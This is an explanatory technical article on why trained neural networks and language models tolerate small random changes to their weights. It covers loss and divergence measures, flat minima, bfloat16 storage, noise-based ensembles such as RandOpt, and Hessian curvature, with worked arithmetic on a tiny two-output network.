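# Why trained neural networks tolerate small changes to their parameters, and what follows for security and reliability

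## What counts as a small change to a network, and how is its effect measured?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the network makes few errors on a set of examples. A large language model has billions of parameters, and they often change after training. Engineers round them to save memory, developers train them further for new tasks, and occasionally a memory chip corrupts one. Trained networks tolerate most of these changes well. A small random change to every parameter usually leaves a network behaving almost as before, but a few carefully chosen changes, or a single unlucky one, can ruin it. Compression, fine-tuning, the marking of models by their owners and the damage from hardware faults all depend on this contrast. Researchers can measure it directly only in models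 whose parameters they can read, so most of the evidence comes from open models of up to about 32 billion parameters, and conclusions about the largest commercial systems are extrapolated from it.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A network arranges its parameters in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums on, usually through some simple nonlinear function. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2, two hidden units, and two possible outputs, the words A and B. The hidden units use the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces any negative sum by zero:

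h₁ = max(0, 1.0·x₁ + 0.5·x₂) = 2
h₂ = max(0, −1.0·x₁ + 1.0·x₂) = 1

The output layer computes one score for each word. These scores are the logits:

z(A) = 0.8·h₁ + 0.4·h₂ = 2.0
z(B) = 0.3·h₁ + 0.4·h₂ = 1.0

To get probabilities, the network raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, which gives A a probability of 0.731 and B 0.269. Greedy decoding always picks the output with the highest score, here A. If A is the correct word, the loss is −ln 0.731 = 0.313. The loss would be lower if the network gave A a higher probability, and zero if that probability were 1. A language model does the same over a vocabulary that often exceeds 100,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave each correct token, and its perplexity is e raised to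 that loss.

### Where changes come from

Any change to the eight weights above is a perturbation, whatever its cause, but different causes change the weights in different ways. An experimenter who adds random noise draws a separate number for each parameter, usually from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with standard deviation σ, so every parameter moves a little and no direction is favoured. Rounding also changes nearly every parameter, but by at most half the gap between neighbouring storable values. Further training moves the parameters in a direction that depends on the new data. A memory fault may change only one parameter out of billions, but that change can be enormous.

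The effect of a change depends on its direction as well as its size. Suppose someone wants to make the small network answer B by changing its weights slightly. They could lower the weight of 0.8 to 0.6, raise the weight of 0.3 to 0.5, change the two output weights of 0.4 to 0.3 for A and 0.5 for B, and reduce the weights into h₁ from 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.95 and 0.4. The logits become 1.35 for A and 1.375 for B, so the network answers B. No weight changed by more than 0.2, and the total length of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is 0.34. A random change of the same length typically shifts the gap between the logits by about 0.4 in either direction, so A almost always stays ahead.

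Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) made the same comparison for language models in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They moved the parameters in a random Gaussian direction and, separately, in the most damaging direction they could find using gradient steps, keeping the total length of the change equal. Benchmark scores held up over some distance in the random direction but collapsed at the smallest step they tried in the damaging direction. The search may not have found the worst direction, so the true worst case is at least as severe as this result.

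### Size needs a yardstick

Noise with σ = 0.002 on each parameter sounds negligible. In a model with 7 billion parameters, its total length is about

0.002 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.002 × 83,666 ≈ 167.

Both numbers describe the same change. For a given change per parameter, the total length grows with the square root of the number of parameters. A length of 167 could mean a tiny change to every parameter or a very large change to one. Total length is a fair way to compare two perturbations of the same model, but it can mislead when the models differ in size.

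Neither number reflects the original size of the weights. A shift of 0.002 is a tenth of a weight of 0.02 but only 1/500 of a weight of 1. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that the raw size of a change can be badly misleading. In a network of rectifiers, multiplying the weights of one layer by any positive number and dividing those of the next by the same number leaves every output unchanged. In the small network, for example, doubling the two weights into h₁ and halving the two weights out of it raises h₁ to 4 and reduces the outgoing weights to 0.4 and 0.15, but the logits are still 2.0 and 1.0. Taking 0.1 off the weight from h₁ to A now lowers A's logit by 0.4 instead of 0.2, so the network appears twice as sensitive even though it computes the same function. Taking an eighth off that weight lowers the logit by 0.2 in both versions.

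For this reason, many experiments scale the noise to the weights. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, sets the noise in each weight matrix in proportion to that matrix's standard deviation. This helps but is incomplete. Zhang, Reid and colleagues point out in *Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (2021) that layer-by-layer corrections cancel only the rescaling of whole layers. Rescaling a single unit, as in the example just given, can still change the measured effect.

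### Measuring the effect

The most direct measure is the change in loss. It needs a text or data set with known correct outputs, and it registers only the probability of those outputs. A divergence compares the complete old distribution p with the new distribution q and needs no correct answers at all. Two are common, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the total variation:

KL = Σ p(v) · ln( p(v) / q(v) )
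TV = ½ Σ | p(v) − q(v) |

Both sums run over every possible output v, and for a language model we average the result over many positions in a text. The last measure is the benchmark score, the share of questions that the model gets right. The table shows how all of these measures change as a single weight in the small network, from h₁ to A, decreases from 0.8.

| Weight | Logit gap, A minus B | Probability of A | Loss | KL | TV | Answer |
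|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 | 0.004 | 0.041 | A |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.646 | 0.437 | 0.017 | 0.085 | A |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.450 | 0.798 | 0.162 | 0.281 | B |

A benchmark score changes only when the gap crosses zero. The answer is right every time down to a weight of 0.6, so the score would stay the same, even though the loss has risen by 40 per cent.

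In the table, doubling the change from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the total variation and quadruples the KL divergence. Felicio (2026) explains why in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*. KL is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so for small changes it grows with the square of the shift in the logits, while the gap between the two leading tokens changes in proportion to the shift. A KL a hundred times smaller therefore means a shift about ten times smaller.

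Felicio also tested how total variation and KL relate to changes in the top-ranked token, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The copies covered nine kinds of change, including Gaussian noise on the weights. The share of positions where the top-ranked token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a total variation of 0.03 means that roughly 3 per cent of token choices differ. The ratio of that share to the square root of KL, however, varied about fourfold across models and texts, which makes KL values from different reports hard to compare.

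In real language models, a score can hold steady for more than one reason. Chen and colleagues found flat stretches when they counted correct answers, but likelihood changed smoothly when they measured it on the same kind of perturbed model. Within the flat stretches, the model often worded its answer differently under greedy decoding but still reached the right result.

Changes to individual answers can also cancel out in a model's overall accuracy. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared 16-bit models with versions compressed by six different schemes, on seven benchmarks. Accuracy differed by 0 to 2 per cent, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes can balance even though a wrong answer to a four-option question has only one right option to change to. The paper's explanation is that wrong answers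 change more easily because they tend to have a smaller margin, which is the difference in probability between the model's best and second-best options. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an average margin of 0.758 where it was right and 0.434 where it was wrong. One 4-bit scheme changed 5.0 per cent of that model's correct answers and 13.2 per cent of its incorrect ones. Perplexity can hide changes in a similar way, because a higher probability on some tokens offsets a lower one on others.

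Dutta and colleagues accordingly distinguish capability metrics (accuracy, perplexity) from distance metrics (KL, flips). Someone who wants the altered model to stand in for the original needs a distance metric, but if only good answers matter, a capability metric is the better choice, because distance does not determine capability. Felicio compared two ways of setting weights in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to zero, both at a KL of 0.10 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Zeroing the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while a method called Wanda, which also considers how strong each weight's input is, raised it by 4.8. The two methods changed nearly the same share of tokens. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports that accuracy held in every model tested as long as KL stayed below 0.01. This is compatible with Felicio's result,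 because it concerns a divergence ten times smaller and comes from uniform random noise, which does not target the weights that arithmetic needs.

### The flat minimum

The idea that a good solution should tolerate small changes to its weights is older than large networks. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) defines a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where ...", and later work still quotes this definition. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber presented an earlier version in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (1994).

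To make the region computable, they replaced it with a box that gives each weight its own range around its trained value. The ranges are as wide as possible, provided that no combination of values inside the box changes the network's outputs by more than a set tolerance. The larger the volume of the box, the flatter the minimum. In the table above, a tolerance of 0.06 in the loss would let the weight of 0.8 fall to 0.7 while the other seven stay fixed. The box condition is stricter because all eight weights may change at once. It is also stricter than requiring the error to stay constant, because two networks can make the same number of mistakes on different inputs.

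Hochreiter and Schmidhuber related flatness to how precisely the weights must be specified. Weights at a sharp minimum must be written with many digits, while many weights at a flat minimum need only a few, so the network takes fewer bits to describe. They argued that these simpler networks should also do better on new data, which remains in dispute. The link between flatness and the number of digits holds whether or not that claim is true, and compressing a model by rounding its weights relies on this link.

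Later authors have used "flat" for several other quantities. Dinh and colleagues list the volume of the region where the loss stays within ε of its minimum, the curvature of the loss (its second derivatives, or Hessian), and a worst-case sharpness measure from Keskar and colleagues. Dinh and colleagues' version of this sharpness measure is proportional to the largest rise in loss within a ball of radius ε around the trained weights, divided by one plus the loss at the centre. A network can be flat on average over random directions but sharp by this worst-case measure, as the eight-weight example suggests.

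### How a computer stores a parameter

Computers hold parameters as floating-point numbers, a binary form of scientific notation. The sign takes one bit. The exponent picks a power of two, and the mantissa gives the digits that multiply it. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa fraction).

Float32 uses 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 23 for the mantissa. Bfloat16, which is common for language models, has the same number of sign and exponent bits but only 7 mantissa bits, so it covers almost the same range of magnitudes with far fewer significant digits.

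In bfloat16, a weight of 0.02, which equals 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, has a stored exponent of 121, or 01111001 in binary. The seven mantissa bits allow steps of 1/128. The nearest fraction to 0.28 is 36/128, so the computer stores about 0.02002 instead. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so noise of 0.002 amounts to about sixteen steps. In float32, neighbouring values are about two billionths apart. Because the step doubles each time the exponent goes up by one, rounding error scales with the weight and is at most about 0.4 per cent of it in bfloat16.

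The effect of flipping a bit depends on which bit it is. For the stored weight of 0.02, flipping the last mantissa bit changes the value by 0.00012, and flipping the sign bit changes it to −0.02. Flipping the highest exponent bit changes the stored exponent from 121 to 249, which makes the weight about 7 × 10³⁶.

Trained weights use only a small part of the range available to them. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (2025) found about 40 of the 256 possible exponent values in the weights of recent language models. In open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, *ZipServ* (2026) found that the seven most common exponents cover over 95 per cent of weights. *LCT* (2026) found that 9 to 11 exponents cover 99 per cent in the main parameter groups of another 8-billion-parameter model. The common exponents are mostly adjacent, and seven adjacent exponents span a factor of 128 from the smallest weight to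 the largest. A single σ for a whole model is therefore a rough but usable yardstick. Any weight smaller than 2 in magnitude has a zero in its highest exponent bit, so a fault that flips this bit always multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸.

Limited precision affects the measurements too. Felicio found that bfloat16 logits are rounded so coarsely that the top two tokens tie exactly in a median of 1.16 per cent of greedy steps. At the smallest perturbations, these ties account for most of the apparent changes in the chosen token. KL can never be negative, but the built-in function in PyTorch, a widely used software library, can return negative values at low precision. According to *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026), the function is least reliable for the compressed models closest to the original.

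## How much change can a trained network absorb?

Researchers usually measure how much change a network can absorb by adding increasing amounts of random noise to its weights until it fails. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, applied this test to chat models' refusal to help with harmful requests. In popular open models, refusals stayed at their original level under small random changes to the weights, then dropped sharply once the changes passed a certain size. Peng and colleagues called the region where refusals hold steady a "safety basin", and later papers have used "basin" for other abilities too.

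In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an early version of *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in knowledge, mathematics and programming. They added Gaussian noise to three open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, and scored the altered models on four benchmarks: MMLU for general ability, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for writing short programs, which are run to see whether they work, and AdvBench for harmful requests that a safe model should refuse.

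All four scores stayed close to those of the unaltered model up to some level of noise and then collapsed. The collapse did not come at the same level for every ability. The region in which general ability survives is the widest, and the regions for coding, mathematics and safety lie inside it, so a chat model under growing noise can lose its refusals or its arithmetic while it still answers general questions. (Chen and colleagues describe Peng and colleagues' earlier result as a gradual decline in safety, though Peng and colleagues themselves report a step.)

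Chen and colleagues compared models from 0.5 billion parameters upwards and found that larger models absorbed more noise, with a wider steady region. Comparing models at equal σ understates this difference if we measure the noise by its total length, because at the same σ the noise added to a 7-billion-parameter model is √14, or about 3.7, times as long as the noise added to a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

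### How many directions are harmless?

A score could stay unchanged along one random direction by chance, so Chen and colleagues bounded the share of directions for which this happens in Qwen2.5-7B. They report 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of random directions leave the AdvBench score unchanged at σ = 0.01.

A bound of this kind needs few samples. If only 90 per cent of directions were harmless, the chance that n randomly drawn directions would all be harmless would be 0.9ⁿ, which drops below 1 per cent at n = 44. Forty-four harmless draws in a row are therefore enough to claim, with 99 per cent confidence, that at least 90 per cent of directions are harmless, however many parameters the network has. Raising the claim to 99 per cent of directions, with the same confidence, would take 459 harmless draws. But random draws can never rule out a harmful direction that takes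 up a vanishingly small share of the space.

The claim's noise level, σ = 0.01, is harder to accept than its statistics. Noise of that size is half as large as a weight of 0.02, and across 7 billion parameters the noise vector has a length of about 840. Elsewhere, Chen and colleagues describe the safety score as constant only up to σ = 0.001, and the noise settings they list stop at 0.003. These figures are hard to reconcile if they concern the same model and scoring. For a model of this size, 0.001 is a better working value, equal to a twentieth of a weight of 0.02.

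Even with a bound of 99.9 per cent, we would know little about deliberate damage, because every ability collapsed at the smallest step Chen and colleagues tried in their most damaging direction. The harm a change does depends on its direction as well as its length, so we cannot give a model's tolerance as a single number. A 7-billion-parameter model can take a random change of length 84 (σ = 0.001) with little loss of accuracy, but a much shorter change in the wrong direction may be enough to ruin it. A random change has almost no component along the few directions that do harm, and the geometry behind this explains most of the tolerance.

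### Is the floor really flat?

The curves that look like a basin all count right and wrong answers, while likelihood changes smoothly under the same kind of noise. This is a serious objection to the word "basin", because a score that counts whole answers can have an abrupt edge even when the network itself changes gradually. For example, suppose noise typically moves the gap between the right option and its best rival on a multiple-choice exam by 0.3 logits. Only questions with a gap of about that size or less are at risk. If these make up 5 per cent of the exam, the score can hardly fall by more than about 5 points, and some wrong answers will become right and offset part of the loss. If the noise then grows until the typical shift is 2 logits, and most questions have gaps smaller than that, the score heads towards guessing. The shift in the logits grew steadily throughout, and the plateau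 ended when the shift became as large as a typical gap.

Chen and colleagues reply that the plateau is real in the sense that matters to a user, since answers stay correct even when the generated sentences change. Their evidence that the sentences change is weak, because it comes from a single AdvBench prompt to which the noisy models give differently worded answers. But a simple calculation supports them. Suppose noise changes 3 per cent of token choices and a worked solution to a GSM8K problem runs to 200 tokens. If the changes are independent, the chance that a solution contains no changed tokens is 0.97²⁰⁰, or about 0.2 per cent, so nearly every solution will differ from the original. If the score still holds, the model must be reaching the right answer through many different wordings, which is a stronger kind of tolerance than a coarse scoring rule would produce by itself.

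The objection and the reply are compatible. Small changes to the parameters leave the share of problems solved roughly constant, but the loss starts to rise as soon as the parameters move away from their trained values. "Basin" is therefore a fair word for the share of problems solved but a misleading one for the loss, which is shaped more like a wide bowl with no flat bottom.

### Random changes that raise a score

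If accuracy were exactly constant on the plateau, no random change could ever improve it. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that in large models many random changes do. They added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005 to every parameter of Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and counted how often the score on a task went up. They call this share the solution density:

δ(m) = P( s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m )

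Here θ stands for the trained parameters, ε for the noise, s for the score and m for the margin of improvement. If m = 0, a perturbation that changes nothing counts as a success, so the interesting cases are positive margins, such as a gain of 5 points. The density rose with model size at each margin Gan and Isola tried.

They also measured the accuracy of 1,000 noisy copies of each model on GSM8K, olympiad questions, and Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. The smallest models were at a local peak in accuracy, where nearly any change made them worse, while the largest were in a shallow valley with many better points nearby. Pretraining lowers the average loss on a huge mixture of text, so the score on Countdown need not be highest where that loss is lowest.

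Some of these improvements must be luck. Suppose noise changes the outcome on 20 of 200 questions, and each change is as likely to help as to hurt. About 2 per cent of such perturbations would gain 5 percentage points or more by luck alone. Those gains would not carry over to new questions, so the stronger test is whether copies chosen on one set of questions also do well on another.

Gan and Isola built a method on exactly this, which they call RandOpt. It works in three steps:

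1. Make N copies of the model, add different random noise to each, and score every copy on a small set of problems from the task.
2. Keep the K copies with the best scores.
3. Give each new problem to all K copies and return the answer that most of them reach.

RandOpt computes no gradients, and all N copies can run at the same time. However, each new problem requires K answers instead of one, though Gan and Isola show that training a single model to imitate the group can reduce this extra computation. With K = 50, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard ways of training a model further, including PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that adjust the weights step by step to increase reward. All methods used the same amount of training computation, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. But RandOpt's results come from a vote among 50 answers per problem, while some of the PPO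 and GRPO results come from a single answer, so the comparison was less equal in the computation used for answering.

Voting alone can greatly improve accuracy. If 51 voters choose between two answers, and each is right 60 per cent of the time independently of the others, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time. Copies of one model share many mistakes, so the real gain is smaller. But wrong answers to a mathematics problem tend to scatter over many values, so the right answer can win with well under half the votes.

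The size of the gains depended heavily on the model and the task. The largest was on Countdown with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whose score rose from 10.8 to 63.6 per cent. Gan and Isola warn that such benchmarks are sensitive to style and formatting, and they attribute the gains partly to better reasoning and partly to better formatting. A model that solves the puzzle but writes the answer in a format the scoring program rejects gets no credit, so a small improvement in formatting can look like a large improvement in ability.

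Gan and Isola's name for what surrounds a large model is a thicket of experts. To test whether the copies really specialize, they scored 500 of them on seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry, ranked them on each task, and computed

D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on different tasks).

D is near 0 when the same copies rank highest on every task, and it rises towards 1 when a copy's rank on one task does not predict its rank on another. In Qwen2.5, D rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the improved copies are specialists. D alone cannot show this, because rankings that reflected only measurement error would also be uncorrelated and give a D near 1. The result is still evidence against the idea that the random parameter changes simply lead to one better all-round model close to the original.

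A toy experiment by Gan and Isola suggests that random perturbations can bring out different behaviours because the training data included many. They tested how a small network continued one-dimensional curves after different kinds of training, drawing 1,000 random perturbations with σ = 0.002. With no training, the perturbations hardly changed the shape of the output. After training on straight lines only, the network already continued a straight line almost perfectly, and the perturbations did not improve it. After training on a mixture of sine waves, lines, sawtooths and other shapes, the perturbed networks continued the same curve in different ways, and some fitted it better than the original network did.

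### The same gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reran Gan and Isola's code on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They confirmed the gains but disagreed with Gan and Isola about the cause. With 5,000 copies and a vote among 50 of them, Gan and Isola had reported improvements of 13.1 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 20.2 on Countdown. Dufour and colleagues got 19.0 and 25.2.

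They first added noise to only part of the model. On Countdown, the unaltered model scored 66.6 per cent and the vote among fully perturbed copies scored 90.8 per cent. Adding noise to a single block of layers recovered much of that gain, whichever block they chose, and later blocks worked best. They then added noise to single components of the first block, and each one recovered at least 85 per cent of the gain. If the improvement came from experts at special places in the full parameter space, noise confined to such a small part of the network should have missed most of them.

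Another experiment left the weights unchanged. Each member of the group is the same frozen model with its own list of random numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary. The member adds these numbers to the logits at every step, for every problem, and picks the token with the highest result. A token is therefore more likely to be picked throughout if its number is positive, and less likely if it is negative. As in RandOpt, the procedure then scores the members on 200 problems, keeps the best, and has them vote.

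The two-word network shows why shifting the logits can stand in for changing the weights. Lowering the weight from h₁ to A from 0.8 to 0.2 reduces A's logit by 1.2, since h₁ is 2, and the answer becomes B. Subtracting 1.2 directly from A's logit has the same effect on this input without changing any weights. On other inputs, the effects differ. If h₁ were 0.5, the weight change would lower A's logit by only 0.3, but the fixed bias would still lower it by 1.2. Dufour and colleagues make the general point with a first-order analysis. A small change to the weights affects the output mainly by shifting the logits, so random shifts in the logits can reproduce much of the effect.

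With random biases, the frozen model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 63.3 to 81.3 per cent, while weight noise reached 74.7 per cent with the same number of candidates and voters. Part of that difference comes from the number of candidates, since weight noise reached 80.7 per cent with five times as many. The table gives the accuracy of the unaltered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct in per cent and the change in percentage points for each method with K = 50. Weight noise had 5,000 candidates and logit noise had 1,000. The column for averaged weights shows the effect of combining the perturbed copies into one model instead of having them vote, and the column for sampling shows the effect of a vote among 50 ordinary random samples from the unaltered model.

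| Task | Unaltered | Averaged weights | Weight noise | Sampling | Logit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | +1.8 | +25.1 | +25.5 | +24.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | +0.1 | +2.3 | +1.9 | +4.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | −1.3 | +17.4 | +14.4 | +18.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 38.0 | −1.5 | +10.3 | +11.8 | +14.5 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | +1.8 | +11.8 | +10.1 | +8.9 |
| ROCStories (stories) | 65.2 | +0.1 | +0.4 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
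| USPTO (chemistry) | 28.6 | +3.3 | +14.0 | +7.7 | +14.1 |

Most of the gaps between the last three columns are small. When Dufour and colleagues gave weight noise and logit noise 5,000 candidates each, they found no statistically significant difference in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Logit noise was better in three and worse in three. With these equal budgets, logit noise beat weight noise on USPTO, the chemistry task, by 42.7 to 39.4 per cent because it predicted the most common type of reaction more often. When every type counted equally, it did worse, at 26.7 per cent against 29.7.

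Ordinary sampling does nearly as well as either method on a strong model, which suggests that most of the gain there comes from producing varied answers and voting on them. Weaker models need the selection step. Sampling draws fresh randomness at every token, so it leaves nothing to reuse on the next problem. A fixed bias or a fixed change to the weights stays the same across problems, so someone can test it on 200 of them, then reuse it if it helps or discard it if it does harm.

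Averaging the weights hardly helped anywhere. We should expect this if the benefit comes from the vote, but it is only weak evidence against a better single model nearby. The average of 50 independent noise vectors is about a seventh as long as each one (1/√50), so the averaged model is close to the original.

Dufour and colleagues have removed the main argument for the thicket, which was RandOpt's success. That success does not show that experts surround the trained weights, because the same gains can be achieved without changing the weights. They found the same in image recognition. When the test images came from a new domain, random changes to the final class scores recovered the gains of random changes to the whole network. But Gan and Isola's density measurement does not depend on voting. They compared single noisy copies with the original, and the share of copies that score higher grows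 with model size, whatever the reason. Dufour and colleagues accept that there may be useful structure around the trained weights, and claim only that the gains do not require it.

### What random changes can and cannot bring out

If shifting the logits is enough, the noisy copies probably contain little that the original lacked. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, arrive at a similar view from deliberate training, and offer it as an explanation of the thickets. They studied 18 language models from seven families. Their starting point was LoRA, a common technique that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction ΔW to add to each weight matrix W. For a hidden state z, which is the list of numbers that reaches the matrix, the correction contributes ΔW·z. With μ as the average hidden state, this splits into two parts:

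ΔW·z = ΔW·μ + ΔW·(z − μ)

The first term is constant across inputs, and the second varies with the input. In the two-word network, if h₁ averages 2 over all inputs, lowering the outgoing weight by 0.6 has a constant part of −1.2 and a variable part of −0.6·(h₁ − 2). Gröger and colleagues replaced each trained correction with its constant part and kept 85 per cent of the gain on 17 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Keeping only the variable part preserved 61 per cent, so the gain does not depend on the constant part alone.

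They then trained the constant push directly, as one vector per layer that the model adds to every hidden state. Average accuracy over the 17 tests was 62.0 per cent for the original models, 74.5 with LoRA and 74.6 with the constant vectors. In a model of 1.5 billion parameters, these vectors contain about 40,000 numbers, compared with 9.2 million for LoRA. Because the push is identical for every input, the differences between the model's answers to different questions must come from the original network.

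Random changes to the weights also act largely as a constant push. Gröger and colleagues measured how closely the change in each input's hidden state lines up with the average change, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. LoRA corrections with random weights scored 0.84 on the 17 tests, compared with 0.91 for trained ones, so much of the alignment does not depend on training. The random corrections pushed in a different direction from the trained ones, with an alignment of only 0.06 between them. This fits what Dufour and colleagues saw. If noise in the weights moves all inputs in roughly the same random direction, then a fixed random bias on the output imitates it reasonably well, and selection picks out the few pushes that happen to favour the task. The match is only suggestive, because LoRA's random corrections are not the same as independent noise on every weight.

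On this account, noise can only bring out abilities the model already has. Gröger and colleagues included two tasks that no pretrained model could already have learned, an arbitrary letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table of words. The constant part of LoRA kept 74 per cent of the gain on these tasks, its lowest share, compared with 92 per cent on tasks such as copying the input or returning its last word. A trained push can store such a table because the training data determine what the push contains, whereas a few thousand random pushes are very unlikely to include one that does.

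## Why does a random change usually do so little?

A random change spreads evenly over every direction the parameters can move, so hardly any of it falls on the few harmful ones. The remaining damage depends on the curvature of the loss around the trained weights.

### The loss near the trained weights

Let θ stand for the trained parameters, Δ for a small change to them and L for the loss. A second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function by its slope and curvature at one point, gives the loss after the change:

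L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g·Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

The gradient g lists the slope of the loss along each parameter. The Hessian H is a square table of second derivatives. Its entry in row i and column j is how fast the slope along parameter i changes as parameter j changes.

We can check the expansion on the two-word network. Lowering the weight from h₁ to A from 0.8 to 0.7 raised the loss from 0.313 to 0.371. The slope along that weight is −0.538 and the second derivative is 0.786, so the expansion predicts a rise of 0.1 × 0.538 + ½ × 0.1² × 0.786 = 0.0577. The true rise is 0.0578. Nearly all of it comes from the slope, because the network is untrained and increasing the weight would still lower its loss.

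Training removes most of the slope because it keeps moving each parameter downhill until little progress remains. In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Sagun, Bottou and LeCun, 2016), small networks finished training with a gradient of length about 0.0001. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that long pretraining makes a language model's gradient small enough for the quadratic term to dominate. Random noise is also as likely to point uphill as downhill, so g·Δ averages to zero whatever the gradient is.

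The quadratic term does not average to zero. Written out, it is half the sum of Hᵢⱼ·Δᵢ·Δⱼ over all pairs of parameters. If the noise on each parameter is independent with standard deviation σ, the product Δᵢ·Δⱼ averages to zero when i and j differ, and to σ² when they are the same. Only the diagonal of the Hessian survives:

expected rise in loss ≈ ½ σ² (H₁₁ + H₂₂ + … ) = ½ σ² tr(H)

The sum of the diagonal, tr(H), is the trace. Doubling σ quadruples the expected rise.

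### A random step against the worst step

A Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions along which the loss curves independently. The curvature along each is its eigenvalue λ, so a step of length r in that direction changes the loss by ½λr². The eigenvalues add up to the trace, so their average is tr(H)/N for N parameters. A random step of length r therefore changes the loss by ½r² tr(H)/N on average, while the worst step of that length changes it by ½r² times the largest eigenvalue.

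Suppose a network has one million parameters, a trace of 1,000 and a largest eigenvalue of 100, and the total length of the change is 0.1. A random change of that length has σ = 0.1/√1,000,000 = 0.0001, so

random direction: ½ × 0.0001² × 1,000 = 0.000005
worst direction: ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5

The worst direction does 100,000 times as much damage. That factor is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue, 100, to the average one, 0.001.

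A random step is very unlikely to do much damage by happening to point along the steepest direction. Its component in that direction has a standard deviation of 0.0001. Raising the loss by 0.005, a hundredth of the worst case, would take a component of 0.01, which is a hundred standard deviations and has a probability below e⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰. If no eigenvalue is negative, the increase in loss also varies little between random directions, with a standard deviation of at most 45 per cent of the mean.

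If we now add nine million parameters that have no effect on the loss, a random step of length 0.1 does a tenth as much damage as before, because most of the step goes into the new directions. The worst step of that length does the same damage as before. If we hold σ fixed instead of the length, the extra parameters make no difference, because the trace has not changed. Chen and colleagues found that larger language models withstand a larger σ. Extra flat directions alone cannot explain this, so the larger models must also have a smaller trace, or their logits must be able to move further before an answer changes.

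### What the measured curvature looks like

The Hessian of a 7-billion-parameter model has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, too many to store, so researchers instead multiply it by chosen vectors, which needs only gradients. *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* (Granziol and Juarev, 2026) approximates Hv by computing the gradient slightly to either side of the trained weights along a vector v, then dividing the difference between the two gradients by the distance between the two points. Hutchinson's method uses such products to estimate the trace, and the Lanczos method uses them to estimate the spectrum, the full set of eigenvalues (Omae, Sakai and colleagues, 2026, *Closed-Form Steepest Descent Direction toward Flat Minima*). Hutchinson's method is almost the same as the noise experiment because it averages vᵀHv over random vectors.

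Sagun, Bottou and LeCun trained networks of 18 to 434 parameters, small enough to calculate the eigenvalues exactly, to separate two clouds of points. Two eigenvalues were large and the rest were clustered around zero. Enlarging the network only added more near zero. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test with 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clouds, each its own class, and found that the number of large eigenvalues matched the number of classes. *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (2019) traces the large eigenvalues to structure in the data. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (Arjevani, 2026) derives the whole pattern from a nearby, more symmetric configuration.

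A language model chooses among thousands of tokens, so by analogy it should have thousands of large eigenvalues. *A Defense of the Quadratic Model* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this in a model with 168 million parameters. The spectrum often split into a long tail and a head of about 8,192 large eigenvalues, which is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and 0.005 per cent of all directions. Most of the head lies in the last weight matrix, which produces the logits. The tail directions involve every type of layer, roughly in proportion to its number of parameters.

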